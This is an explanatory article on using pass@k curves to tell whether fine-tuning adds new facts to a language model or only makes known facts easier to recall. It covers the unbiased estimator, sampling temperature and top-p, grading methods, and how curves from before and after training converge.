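# Pass@k curves as a measure of how easily a language model recalls facts before and after fine-tuning

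## Factual recall, repeated sampling and fine-tuning

A pass@k curve shows how the share of questions a language model gets right grows with k, the number of answers it may give to each question. A question counts as right if at least one of the k answers is correct. Researchers first used the measure on computer programs, where they could test each attempt by running it, and later applied it to factual questions, such as where a person was born.

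Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. If a model scores better on factual questions afterward, fine-tuning may have added new facts or made facts the model had already learned easier to recall. One attempt per question can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases a wrong answer becomes right. Many attempts per question can distinguish them, because a fact that was merely hard to recall should have appeared in some answers before fine-tuning too. This is why the pass@k curve is plotted for the model both before and after fine-tuning.

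### One question, five answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so several answers to the same question can each have some probability. Suppose someone asks a model where Edda Marlund, an invented composer, was born, and the correct answer is Drammen. The numbers below are also invented, and the example treats each town as a single token.

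| Answer | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 46% | 67% |
| Oslo | 27% | 23% |
| Trondheim | 15% | 7% |
| Stavanger | 9% | 2.6% |
| Drammen (correct) | 3% | 0.3% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so here it answers Bergen every time the question is repeated. Sampling picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so any answer in the table can come up. Temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. At temperature 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the leading answers, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

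At temperature 1, then, one sampled answer has a 3% chance of being Drammen. This is the question's single-sample success probability, p. The chance that 32 independent samples all miss is 0.97^32, or about 0.38, so Drammen appears at least once in 32 samples about 62% of the time. With 128 samples, this rises to 98%. At temperature 0.5, 32 samples from the same model would contain Drammen only about 9% of the time. So p depends on the prompt and the sampling setting as well as the model.

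Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct, averaged over a benchmark's questions. The number of samples, k, is the sampling budget, and low-budget recall means getting the correct answer within one or a few samples. Pass@1 differs from greedy accuracy. If Bergen had been the right answer, greedy decoding would have succeeded every time, but a single sample would have succeeded only 46% of the time.

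Real models show this kind of spread. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 on a trivia benchmark and found patterns that greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per question, would not show. On some questions, a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one occasionally. The Marlund question, with Bergen at 46%, falls just short of that threshold. On other questions, a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often, or more than ten different answers appeared, sometimes including the right one.

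### Closed-book questions

In closed-book question answering, a model answers factual questions without access to any outside source. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which describes the model as having to "look up information" stored in its parameters. The facts a model can recall this way are its parametric knowledge, as distinct from information that a search system supplies with the question.

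Repeated sampling can show a fact's accessibility, meaning how readily the model produces the correct answer, but it cannot show directly whether the fact is stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) estimates accessibility as the share of correct answers among 128 samples, and treats it as a practical proxy rather than proof that a fact is present or absent. For Marlund, the expected count is about 4 correct answers in 128. The chance of getting none is 2%, and the question would then wrongly look like one the model cannot answer at all.

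Five sets of questions recur in this research:

- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymised Google queries, for which annotators marked answers on Wikipedia pages, as Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Questions*.
- TriviaQA holds 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) published in *TriviaQA*.
- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has about 14,000 template questions on 16 kinds of relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Many concern obscure subjects, with Wikipedia page views as the gauge of obscurity.
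- SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, made it hard on purpose: a question went in only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong.
- EntityQuestions covers 24 Wikidata relations with questions like "Where was Arve Furset born?". Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built it to test search systems, and others later took it over for closed-book work.

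The question sets differ widely in difficulty. Before any fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that Yang and colleagues tested got 64% of TriviaQA right under greedy decoding, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA. The low SimpleQA score matters because some kinds of fine-tuning depend on the model producing a correct answer at least occasionally.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning

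Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and therefore the probabilities in the table above. The fine-tuning methods that researchers compare on factual questions differ in where the training answers come from and whether training uses wrong answers.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a question and its reference answer, which raises the probability of that answer. Here, the trainer would show the model "Drammen". This works however unlikely the answer was beforehand, so in principle it can add a new fact to the weights.

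Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one to favour and one to disfavour. Yang and colleagues paired each reference answer with the most common wrong answer in 16 samples from the model before training. In the example, this would most likely pair Drammen with Bergen. The pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so if Oslo became a more common answer than Bergen during training, the pair would still contain Bergen.

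Rejection fine-tuning samples several answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question, kept one correct answer at random, skipped any question with no correct sample, and repeated the cycle with the updated model up to 15 times. An answer with a probability of 3% has about a 14% chance of appearing among five samples, so this procedure would skip Marlund's question in most of the early rounds.

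Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also starts from the model's own samples, but it uses the incorrect ones as well. A checker gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 or 0. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the checker is a judge model, a second language model that compares the meaning of each answer with the reference, so a correct answer earns the reward even if it is worded differently.

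Their main algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO scores every answer against the average of its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which determines how much the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. Suppose the correct answer, Drammen, appears once in a group of five. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so Drammen gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each of the four wrong answers gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The update makes Drammen more probable and the other towns in the group less probable.

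If all five answers are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so the advantages are all zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all five are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and give their probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the size of the group. For Marlund's question, that is 86% with groups of five and 14% with the 64 answers per question that *DeepSeekMath* used. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight.

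Engineers mostly treat groups whose answers are all right or all wrong as waste. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of questions with only wrong answers at a given point in training and the model's relative performance at that point. This is weak evidence that the lack of training signal from these questions hurts performance, because a weaker model will get more questions entirely wrong anyway.

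In factual recall, the reward only marks answers that the model has already produced. If the correct answer is Drammen and the model never produces it, nothing in the training signal points to it. GRPO usually also includes a KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this term still acts when every answer in a group gets the same reward. But the term carries no information about which town is correct.

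A model can still learn the answer to a question after one all-wrong group, because training returns to the question. Yang and colleagues sampled each training question five times in each of eight passes, or 40 times in total. A correct answer whose probability stayed at 3% would appear at least once about 70% of the time, and training could then reinforce it. Its probability can also rise before it is sampled, because updates from other questions change the same weights. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million is much less likely to be sampled and reinforced.

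### From programs to facts

Pass@k comes from code generation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++. They reported its "success rate at B", the fraction of programs it got right within B trials. The most probable translation worked about a quarter of the time, and with 100 trials their best method reached 44.7%. The system tried candidates roughly in order from most to least probable, rather than sampling them at random.

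Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited the pass@k metric to Kulal and colleagues, used it with random samples and supplied an unbiased estimator for it. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. This gain is directly useful in programming because a programmer can run tests to find a working program among the 100 samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle. Someone asking a factual question has no oracle. If they asked 32 times about Marlund, Bergen would be the most common answer, and they could not tell that the single answer of Drammen was right. For facts, pass@k is therefore a way to examine a model's distribution of answers, and a poor measure of how useful the model is to the person asking.

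*DeepSeekMath* is an early example of using pass@K to diagnose what training changes in a model, in this case on mathematics. On two benchmarks, it compares a model before and after reinforcement learning and finds that the training raised the accuracy of a majority vote among K samples but not pass@K. It interprets this as correct answers moving up among the candidates the model already produced, with no gain in its fundamental capabilities.

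Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to factual recall, with budgets of up to 256 samples. Facts suit the question better than mathematics in one respect, because a model cannot work out a stranger's birthplace the way it can work out an unfamiliar sum. To exclude reasoning, they told the models to give only a short answer. They also removed every test question that their screening matched to a fact in the training set, since a better score on those questions might only show that the model had memorised the answers. Training supplied no answers to the held-out questions, so a gain on them has to come from easier access to facts already stored in the model or from better guessing.

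On the simplest reading, if fine-tuning makes known facts easier to recall, the pass@k curve should start higher after training, and the curve from before training should catch up as k grows. If fine-tuning adds new facts, more samples should not close the gap. Yang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed substantially by 256 samples, and they concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly improved recall of facts the models already held.

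## How a pass@k curve is measured

Whether two curves draw together depends partly on how researchers measure them. The procedure is the same for programs and for facts:

1. Fix the prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Draw n answers to each question, starting afresh each time so that no answer influences another.
3. Grade each answer as right or wrong and count the right ones, c.
4. Use n and c to estimate pass@k for that question, for every k up to n.
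5. Average the estimates over all the questions and plot the result against k.

The k axis is usually logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of attempts takes up the same width. On a linear axis running to 256, the first eight attempts would fill only 3% of the width.

Yang and colleagues kept 3,300 test questions from Natural Questions. At 256 answers per question, each model would produce 844,800 answers. They needed tens of millions of gradings across training and analysis.

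Sampling provides an estimate of a question's single-sample success probability, p, when p is hard to calculate from the model's token probabilities. In the Marlund example, p can be read off the table only because each town is treated as one token. Real answers often run to several tokens and can be worded in many ways, such as "Drammen", "Drammen, Norway" or "She was born in Drammen", and p is the total probability of all of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall that draws eight answers per question, gives multi-token answers as one reason for sampling. Another reason is that most proprietary models do not expose their token probabilities.

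### Estimating pass@k from n answers

The simplest way to estimate pass@5 is to draw five answers to each question and check whether any is right. Chen and colleagues point out that this estimate can be noisy, so they draw more than k answers and use all of them.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and two are right. Write each answer on a card, shuffle the cards and deal five. The chance that all five are wrong is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.222, so the chance of at least one right answer is 0.778. Counting hands gives the same number. There are 252 ways to choose five cards from ten, 56 of those hands contain only wrong answers, and 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. For any n, c and k, the estimate is

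$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every set of k answers contains a right one, so the estimate is 1.

The formula is awkward to compute directly because the numbers of hands are so large. With n = 256 and k = 128, the denominator has 76 digits. Chen and colleagues simplify the ratio first and multiply it out term by term. One way to write the simplified form is

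$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{i}\right)$$

This formula has one factor for each right answer. For the ten cards, it gives 1 − (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10), which is again 0.778.

A shortcut is to estimate p as c/n and substitute it into the definition of pass@k. With two right answers out of ten and k = 5, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672. This is equivalent to drawing the five answers with replacement, so the same wrong answer can be drawn more than once.

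We can check which estimate is correct on average by using a question whose p is known. For Marlund's birthplace, p is 3%, so the true pass@5 is 1 − 0.97^5 = 0.141. The table shows the estimate each method would give after ten samples.

| Right answers in ten samples | How often this happens | Estimator | Plug-in shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 22.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
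| 3 | 0.3% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 or more | 0.01% | above 0.97 | above 0.92 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 0.141 | 0.117 |

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value. The shortcut comes out about a sixth too low.

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, even when errors in p cancel out, because pass@k is a concave function of p, rising steeply at first and then flattening. For example, a question with a true p of 0.2 has a pass@5 of 0.672. If the sample gives an estimate of 0.3 for p, the shortcut gives 0.832, which is 0.16 too high. If the estimate is 0.1, the shortcut gives 0.410, which is 0.26 too low.

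*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that averaging over all subsets of k answers gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. For example, any five of ten independent answers are themselves independent, so the probability that they include a correct one is exactly pass@5. The estimate is the fraction of the 252 possible subsets of five that include a correct answer, so its expected value is also pass@5.

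Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. The expected value of anything computed from n answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) therefore recommends the card-dealing estimator when each question has at least k answers, and a fitted statistical model when k is larger than the number of answers.

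The shortcut's bias matters most in comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even with more than five times as many samples as k, and that scores could seem to improve simply because there were more samples. If researchers drew more answers from the model after training than before, the shortcut could show a gain even if the model hadn't improved. Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't support the claim in *QuestA* (2025), a study of reasoning, that the shortcut's problem is high variance. With few samples, the unbiased estimator may be slightly noisier than the shortcut.

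### How many answers to draw

When n equals k, the sampled answers form only one possible set of k, so the estimate for a single question is 1 if the set contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, but it is as noisy as drawing k answers and checking them. For Marlund's question at k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.35 with five answers and 0.24 with ten. Walder and Karkhanis show that for large n the variance falls in proportion to 1/n.

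It is therefore better to draw more answers than the largest k on the plot. Chen and colleagues drew 200 and reported pass@k up to 100, and *QuestA* also uses at least twice k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the most noise that a limited number of answers can cause and concludes that two to four times k is enough. On a benchmark of 974 programming problems, its worst-case 95% margin of error is at most 2 percentage points. This margin covers the randomness of the answers but not the choice of questions.

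Not every study follows this advice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They use the unbiased estimator but set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. At that k, each question therefore counts as either solved or unsolved. One of their benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 competition problems, so chance success or failure on one problem moves the last point on the curve by 3.3 percentage points. Readers also look at that end of the curve to see whether the model before training has caught up with the trained one.

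Yang and colleagues describe checking whether a correct answer appears within the first k samples, so each question scores 0 or 1 at every k. These scores are noisy, but averaging over 3,300 questions reduces the standard error from sampling to at most 0.9 percentage points, compared with up to 9 points for 30 questions.

### How temperature changes a curve

A fair comparison uses the same prompt, temperature, top-p (a cut-off for unlikely tokens), answer length limit, grader and questions for both models. Changing most of these can change the measured p even when the model's weights stay the same, and the difference would look like an effect of training on the plot. Different questions would change the average for reasons unrelated to either model.

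Temperature can even make curves cross. For example, a benchmark might have two questions on which the model has the same answer probabilities as in the Marlund example. The right answer to the first question is Drammen, which has a probability of 3% at temperature 1 and 0.3% at temperature 0.5. The right answer to the second is Bergen, which has a probability of 46% at temperature 1 and 67% at temperature 0.5.

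| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 54% |

Both curves come from the same model, sampled at different temperatures. At the lower temperature, its score is higher with one attempt and much lower with 32. Someone who saw only the curves might conclude that training had made the model more reliable but reduced the range of questions it could answer.

For any single question, the best temperature is the same at every k, because whatever raises p also raises pass@k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) explains why the best temperature for a whole benchmark can still change with k. A larger k gives more weight to the questions with low p. With 32 attempts, the model is almost certain to get the Bergen question right at either temperature, so only the Drammen question affects which temperature is better.

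Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if raising the temperature helps low-p questions proportionally more than high-p ones and performance has a single peak as temperature varies. Without such conditions it can fall, and Jeong constructs an example in which it drops from 1 towards 5/12. In practice it often rises. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A curve drawn at one temperature may therefore show a model's best performance at only some values of k.

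*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how p changes with temperature for individual questions, typically using 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, p started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, p started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. The questions tested programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the peaks may be at different temperatures for factual recall.

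At temperature zero, though, p is either 0 or 1 for every question, so extra attempts don't improve the result and the pass@k curve is flat at the greedy accuracy.

Greedy accuracy can still be close to pass@1 at a higher temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. Pass@128 could still differ much more between the two temperatures, because the curve is flat at temperature 0 but can rise at temperature 1. The difference between greedy decoding and sampling also matters when reading Yang and colleagues, who use greedy decoding for their main accuracy figures and sampling for their curves.

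### Top-p and the settings researchers used

Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens before the model picks one. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level, often 0.95.

This can be a serious problem when the aim is to find rarely recalled facts. In the Marlund example at temperature 1, Bergen, Oslo, Trondheim and Stavanger add up to 97%. With top-p at 0.95, the model samples only from these four, so Drammen never appears, however many samples are drawn. If training raises Drammen from 3% to 6%, the other four add up to only 94%, and the model can sample Drammen too. The after-training curve would then seem to show a newly reachable fact, although the model already gave Drammen a 3% probability before training. Setting top-p to 1.0 removes the cut-off.

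| Study | Temperature | Top-p | Largest k | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | varied with k | 0.95 | 100 | unit tests |
| Yue and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.95 | up to 1,024 | final-answer checks or unit tests |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 256 | judge model |

Yue and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.6 after trying several. Above 1.0, the before-training model did worse because its text became less coherent, while the after-training model changed relatively little. Yang and colleagues used 1.0 because they had sampled answers at that temperature during training. Incoherence is probably less of a concern in their experiments because the answers are only a few tokens long. Their settings also leave the model's probabilities unchanged, which makes the result easier to interpret.

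Two models sampled at the same temperature can still differ in how varied their answers are. Training often concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer tokens, which lowers its entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. On a set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.22 for the trained model at temperature 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy to 0.47, close to that of the original model at 0.6. The trained model then did slightly better but still fell behind the original when many answers were sampled, so lower variety explained only part of the gap.

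The standard comparison, at equal temperatures, shows how training changed the model's output under one fixed setting, but not whether a higher temperature would have removed the difference. Comparing the curves at equal entropies shows how much of the difference remains once the lost variety is restored.

### The prompt and the length limit

The prompt can change a curve as much as the sampling settings do. When Yang and colleagues replaced their short-answer prompt with an instruction to think step by step, the accuracy of models that had not yet been fine-tuned often rose, though not consistently across models and question sets. Because a prompt can raise accuracy without any fine-tuning, using a different prompt for each model would make the curves hard to interpret.

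*Thinking to Recall* (2026) tests models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and draws a pass@k curve for each mode on SimpleQA and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The weights are the same in both modes, so any gap between the curves comes from reasoning before answering.

Using the same prompt for both models can still favour one of them. Yue and colleagues gave both the same prompt without worked examples. Before training, the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, but with enough attempts they also gave correct, properly formatted solutions. Some of the improvement at small k may therefore come from learning the expected format. This is less likely in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because their models had already learned to follow instructions before this training.

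The limit on answer length also affects the curve. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. If a model reaches the limit before giving its final result, the grader has nothing to accept. A low limit would therefore penalise whichever model writes more. A birthplace takes only a few tokens, so the limit makes little difference unless the model reasons first.

### Exact match or a judge model

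Unit tests can check a program regardless of how it is written, but checking factual answers requires another way to handle different wordings. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference, sometimes after removing differences such as capital letters. If the reference is "Drammen", a strict version rejects "Drammen, Norway".

Exact match can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose a model gives the right town half the time but uses the reference wording in only a tenth of those answers. Its pass@1 is 50% if any wording counts and 5% under exact match. With 64 attempts, the exact-match score rises to 96%, because at least one attempt usually has the expected wording. The curve would make a well-recalled fact look like one the model rarely produces. Training that only taught the model to write "Drammen" without the country would then look like a large improvement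 in recall.

A judge model avoids much of this. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, with instructions adapted from SimpleQA. Under these instructions, the judge should accept "sasha and malia obama" as the names of Barack Obama's children, but reject "Malia" alone or an answer that adds a third name. *Thinking to Recall* also uses SimpleQA's grading instructions, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Small differences in height between the two studies' curves could therefore come from the judges.

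Yang and colleagues also tested exact match as the reward during reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, their Llama model's score rose from 30.2% to 32.1% with exact match and to 46.4% with the judge. The other two models showed the same pattern. They attribute the difference to sparse rewards, since exact match gives no reward for a correct answer that is worded differently. When they compared the judge with human graders on 200 answers, every mistake it made was rejecting a correct answer.

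## What gives a curve its shape, and why two curves draw together

A benchmark's pass@k curve is the average of one curve per question, and each question's curve depends on a single number, its single-sample success probability p. A sampled answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. For one question, therefore,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

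Suppose fine-tuning raises p on some question from 0.02 to 0.2.

| Attempts (k) | Before (p = 0.02) | After (p = 0.2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.832 | 0.683 |
| 12 | 0.215 | 0.931 | 0.716 |
| 64 | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.274 |
| 256 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The gap between the curves widens at first, peaks at 12 attempts and has almost closed by 256, even though the after-training model is still ten times as likely to get the question right on any one attempt. The gap closes only because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the after-training curve levels off early while the before-training curve keeps rising.

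*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a lower bound of 1 − e^(−kp) and an upper bound of kp for pass@k on one question. When kp is well below 1, the bounds are nearly equal, so pass@k grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Pass@k is at least 63% at k = 1/p and at least 95% at k = 3/p. For the Marlund question, where p is 3%, those points are at about 33 and 100 attempts.

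On a logarithmic k axis, this produces an S-shaped curve, and changing p shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. In the example above, the before-training model needs about 34 attempts to reach a pass@k of 50%, and the after-training model needs about 3. To reach 99%, they need about 228 and 21. The ratio is about 11 at any pass@k, so the horizontal distance between the two curves stays constant even as the vertical distance shrinks toward zero with increasing k.

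The same formula shows that, when k is large, pass@k reflects mainly improvements on questions where p is small. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, work out how much a small rise in p adds to pass@k. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) The gain per unit of p is the slope of the formula, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which falls close to zero once p is well above 1/k. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 lifts a question's pass@256 from 23% to 40%. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds almost nothing, because pass@256 was already within a few trillionths of 1. At k = 1, pass@k is simply p, so the second rise adds 800 times as much as the first.

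### From one question to a whole benchmark

On a single question, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of success, every 34 further attempts halve that chance. A benchmark whose questions all had the same p would behave the same way, but real benchmarks usually improve far more slowly.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They found that the logarithm of pass@k often approximately follows a power law in k. This means that each doubling of k multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, so it takes more and more attempts to get the same improvement. One of their models clearly departed from this pattern on a set of formal proofs.

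Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted the same form to Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia, a family of open models, on 128 mathematics problems. For the version with 12 billion parameters the fit is

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx 4.113\,k^{-0.370}$$

This means pass@k is about 1.6% with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. But when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the problems separately, each followed the exponential curve the formula predicts.

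They explain the difference by how p varies across questions. With k attempts, a model solves nearly every question whose p is well above 1/k and hardly any whose p is well below it. Doubling k halves this threshold, so the gain depends on how many questions have p between the old threshold and the new one. If the benchmark has many questions with ever smaller p, each doubling lets the model solve a few more, and the curve keeps climbing slowly up to very large k.

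Their theorem makes this exact. Suppose that near zero the density of p across questions behaves like Cp^(b−1), for positive constants C and b. Then for large k

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. Once pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of questions still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k can only come from a density of this kind. A smaller b means that more of the questions crowd towards zero and the curve rises more slowly.

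Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over the questions. Write z for pk, the expected number of correct answers in k attempts. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the density Cp^(b−1) becomes C(z/k)^(b−1). Collecting the powers of k leaves Ck^(−b) outside an integral over z that equals Γ(b).

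How quickly the unsolved share falls depends heavily on how p is spread across questions. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every question instead has p = 0.5, pass@1 is still 50%, but only 0.2% of questions remain unsolved after 9 attempts. A spread of difficulties is not always enough to produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when p is uniform between some positive minimum and a maximum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially, as it does when every question has the same p.

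This affects how quickly two curves should draw together. For Pythia models of different sizes, the fitted exponents run from 0.19 to 0.37. If the before-training and after-training models both had b = 0.35, raising k from 256 to 4,096 would remove only about 62% of the gap between them. A gap still open at 256 samples could therefore close only at a much larger k. These exponents come from mathematics problems, though, and factual recall may have a different exponent or no power law at all.

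### Cover@τ

A pass@k curve reduces the distribution of p across questions to one number at each k. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose looking at the distribution directly in *Beyond Pass@k*. They define Cover@τ, written G(τ) in the formula below, as the share of questions whose single-sample success probability is at least τ. Cover@0.8 is the share of questions the model gets right at least 80% of the time. Cover@0.01 also includes questions it gets right as little as 1% of the time.

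Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For one question, the slope k(1 − τ)^(k−1) adds up to 1 − (1 − p)^k as τ runs from 0 to p. Each threshold τ therefore counts towards a question's pass@k, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1), only if p is at least τ. Across the benchmark, the share of questions for which it counts is G(τ), so

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 G(\tau)\,k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) are the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution, so they add up to 1. This is also the distribution of the smallest of k random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which gives another way to see the identity. If each attempt corresponds to one of these numbers and is correct when the number is at most p, then at least one of the k attempts is correct exactly when the smallest number is at most p.

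At k = 1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards τ = 0, and its mean is 1/(k + 1). At k = 256 the mean is τ = 0.0039, and nine-tenths of the weight lies below 0.009. The gap between two models at pass@256 therefore depends on how many questions each has with p above roughly 0.004. It makes almost no difference whether a question has p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the share of questions with p above zero.

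Dragoi and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate what pass@k leaves out. The first has p = 0.5 on every question, while the second has p = 1 on half the questions and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model reaches 99.9% with ten attempts, but the second stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. The first model's pass@k is therefore never lower than the second's, even though its Cover@0.8 is zero and the second's is 50%.

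### A benchmark of 100 questions

An invented benchmark shows how easier recall and new facts can look alike. Before training, the model has a p of 0.9 on 20 questions, 0.03 on 30, 0.002 on 20 and 0 on the remaining 30. Two different kinds of training then change it:

- Training A makes every answer that the model could already produce easier to sample. The 0.9 questions rise to 0.95, the 0.03 questions to 0.5 and the 0.002 questions to 0.01. The 30 questions at zero stay there.
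- Training B has the same effect on the 0.9 and 0.03 questions and leaves the 0.002 questions alone, but it also teaches the model 10 facts that it could not produce before. Those 10 questions go from 0 to 0.5.

| Attempts (k) | Before | After A | After B | Gap, A | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 34.2% | 39.0% | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| 16 | 32.2% | 53.0% | 60.6% | 20.8 | 28.4 |
| 256 | 58.0% | 68.5% | 68.0% | 10.5 | 10.0 |
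| 1,024 | 67.4% | 70.0% | 77.4% | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| 4,096 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 | 10.0 |

(Gaps are in percentage points.)

At k = 256, the two gaps are almost the same size, 10.5 points for A and 10.0 for B, although only B added any facts. Since k = 16, A's gap has narrowed by about half and B's by about two-thirds. Someone who stopped at k = 256 and took narrowing as the sign of easier recall would, if anything, wrongly pick B.

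The gaps at k = 256 in A and B come from different questions. In A, nearly all of the gap comes from the 20 questions that moved from 0.002 to 0.01, because only those are near the level that pass@256 measures. In B, it comes from the 10 new facts. In both cases, the 30 questions that went from 0.03 to 0.5 supply most of the improvement at k = 1 but almost none at k = 256.

A and B eventually diverge with more attempts. By 4,096 attempts A's gap has closed, because the before-training model also has a non-zero p on all 70 questions. B's gap stays at 10 points regardless of the number of attempts.

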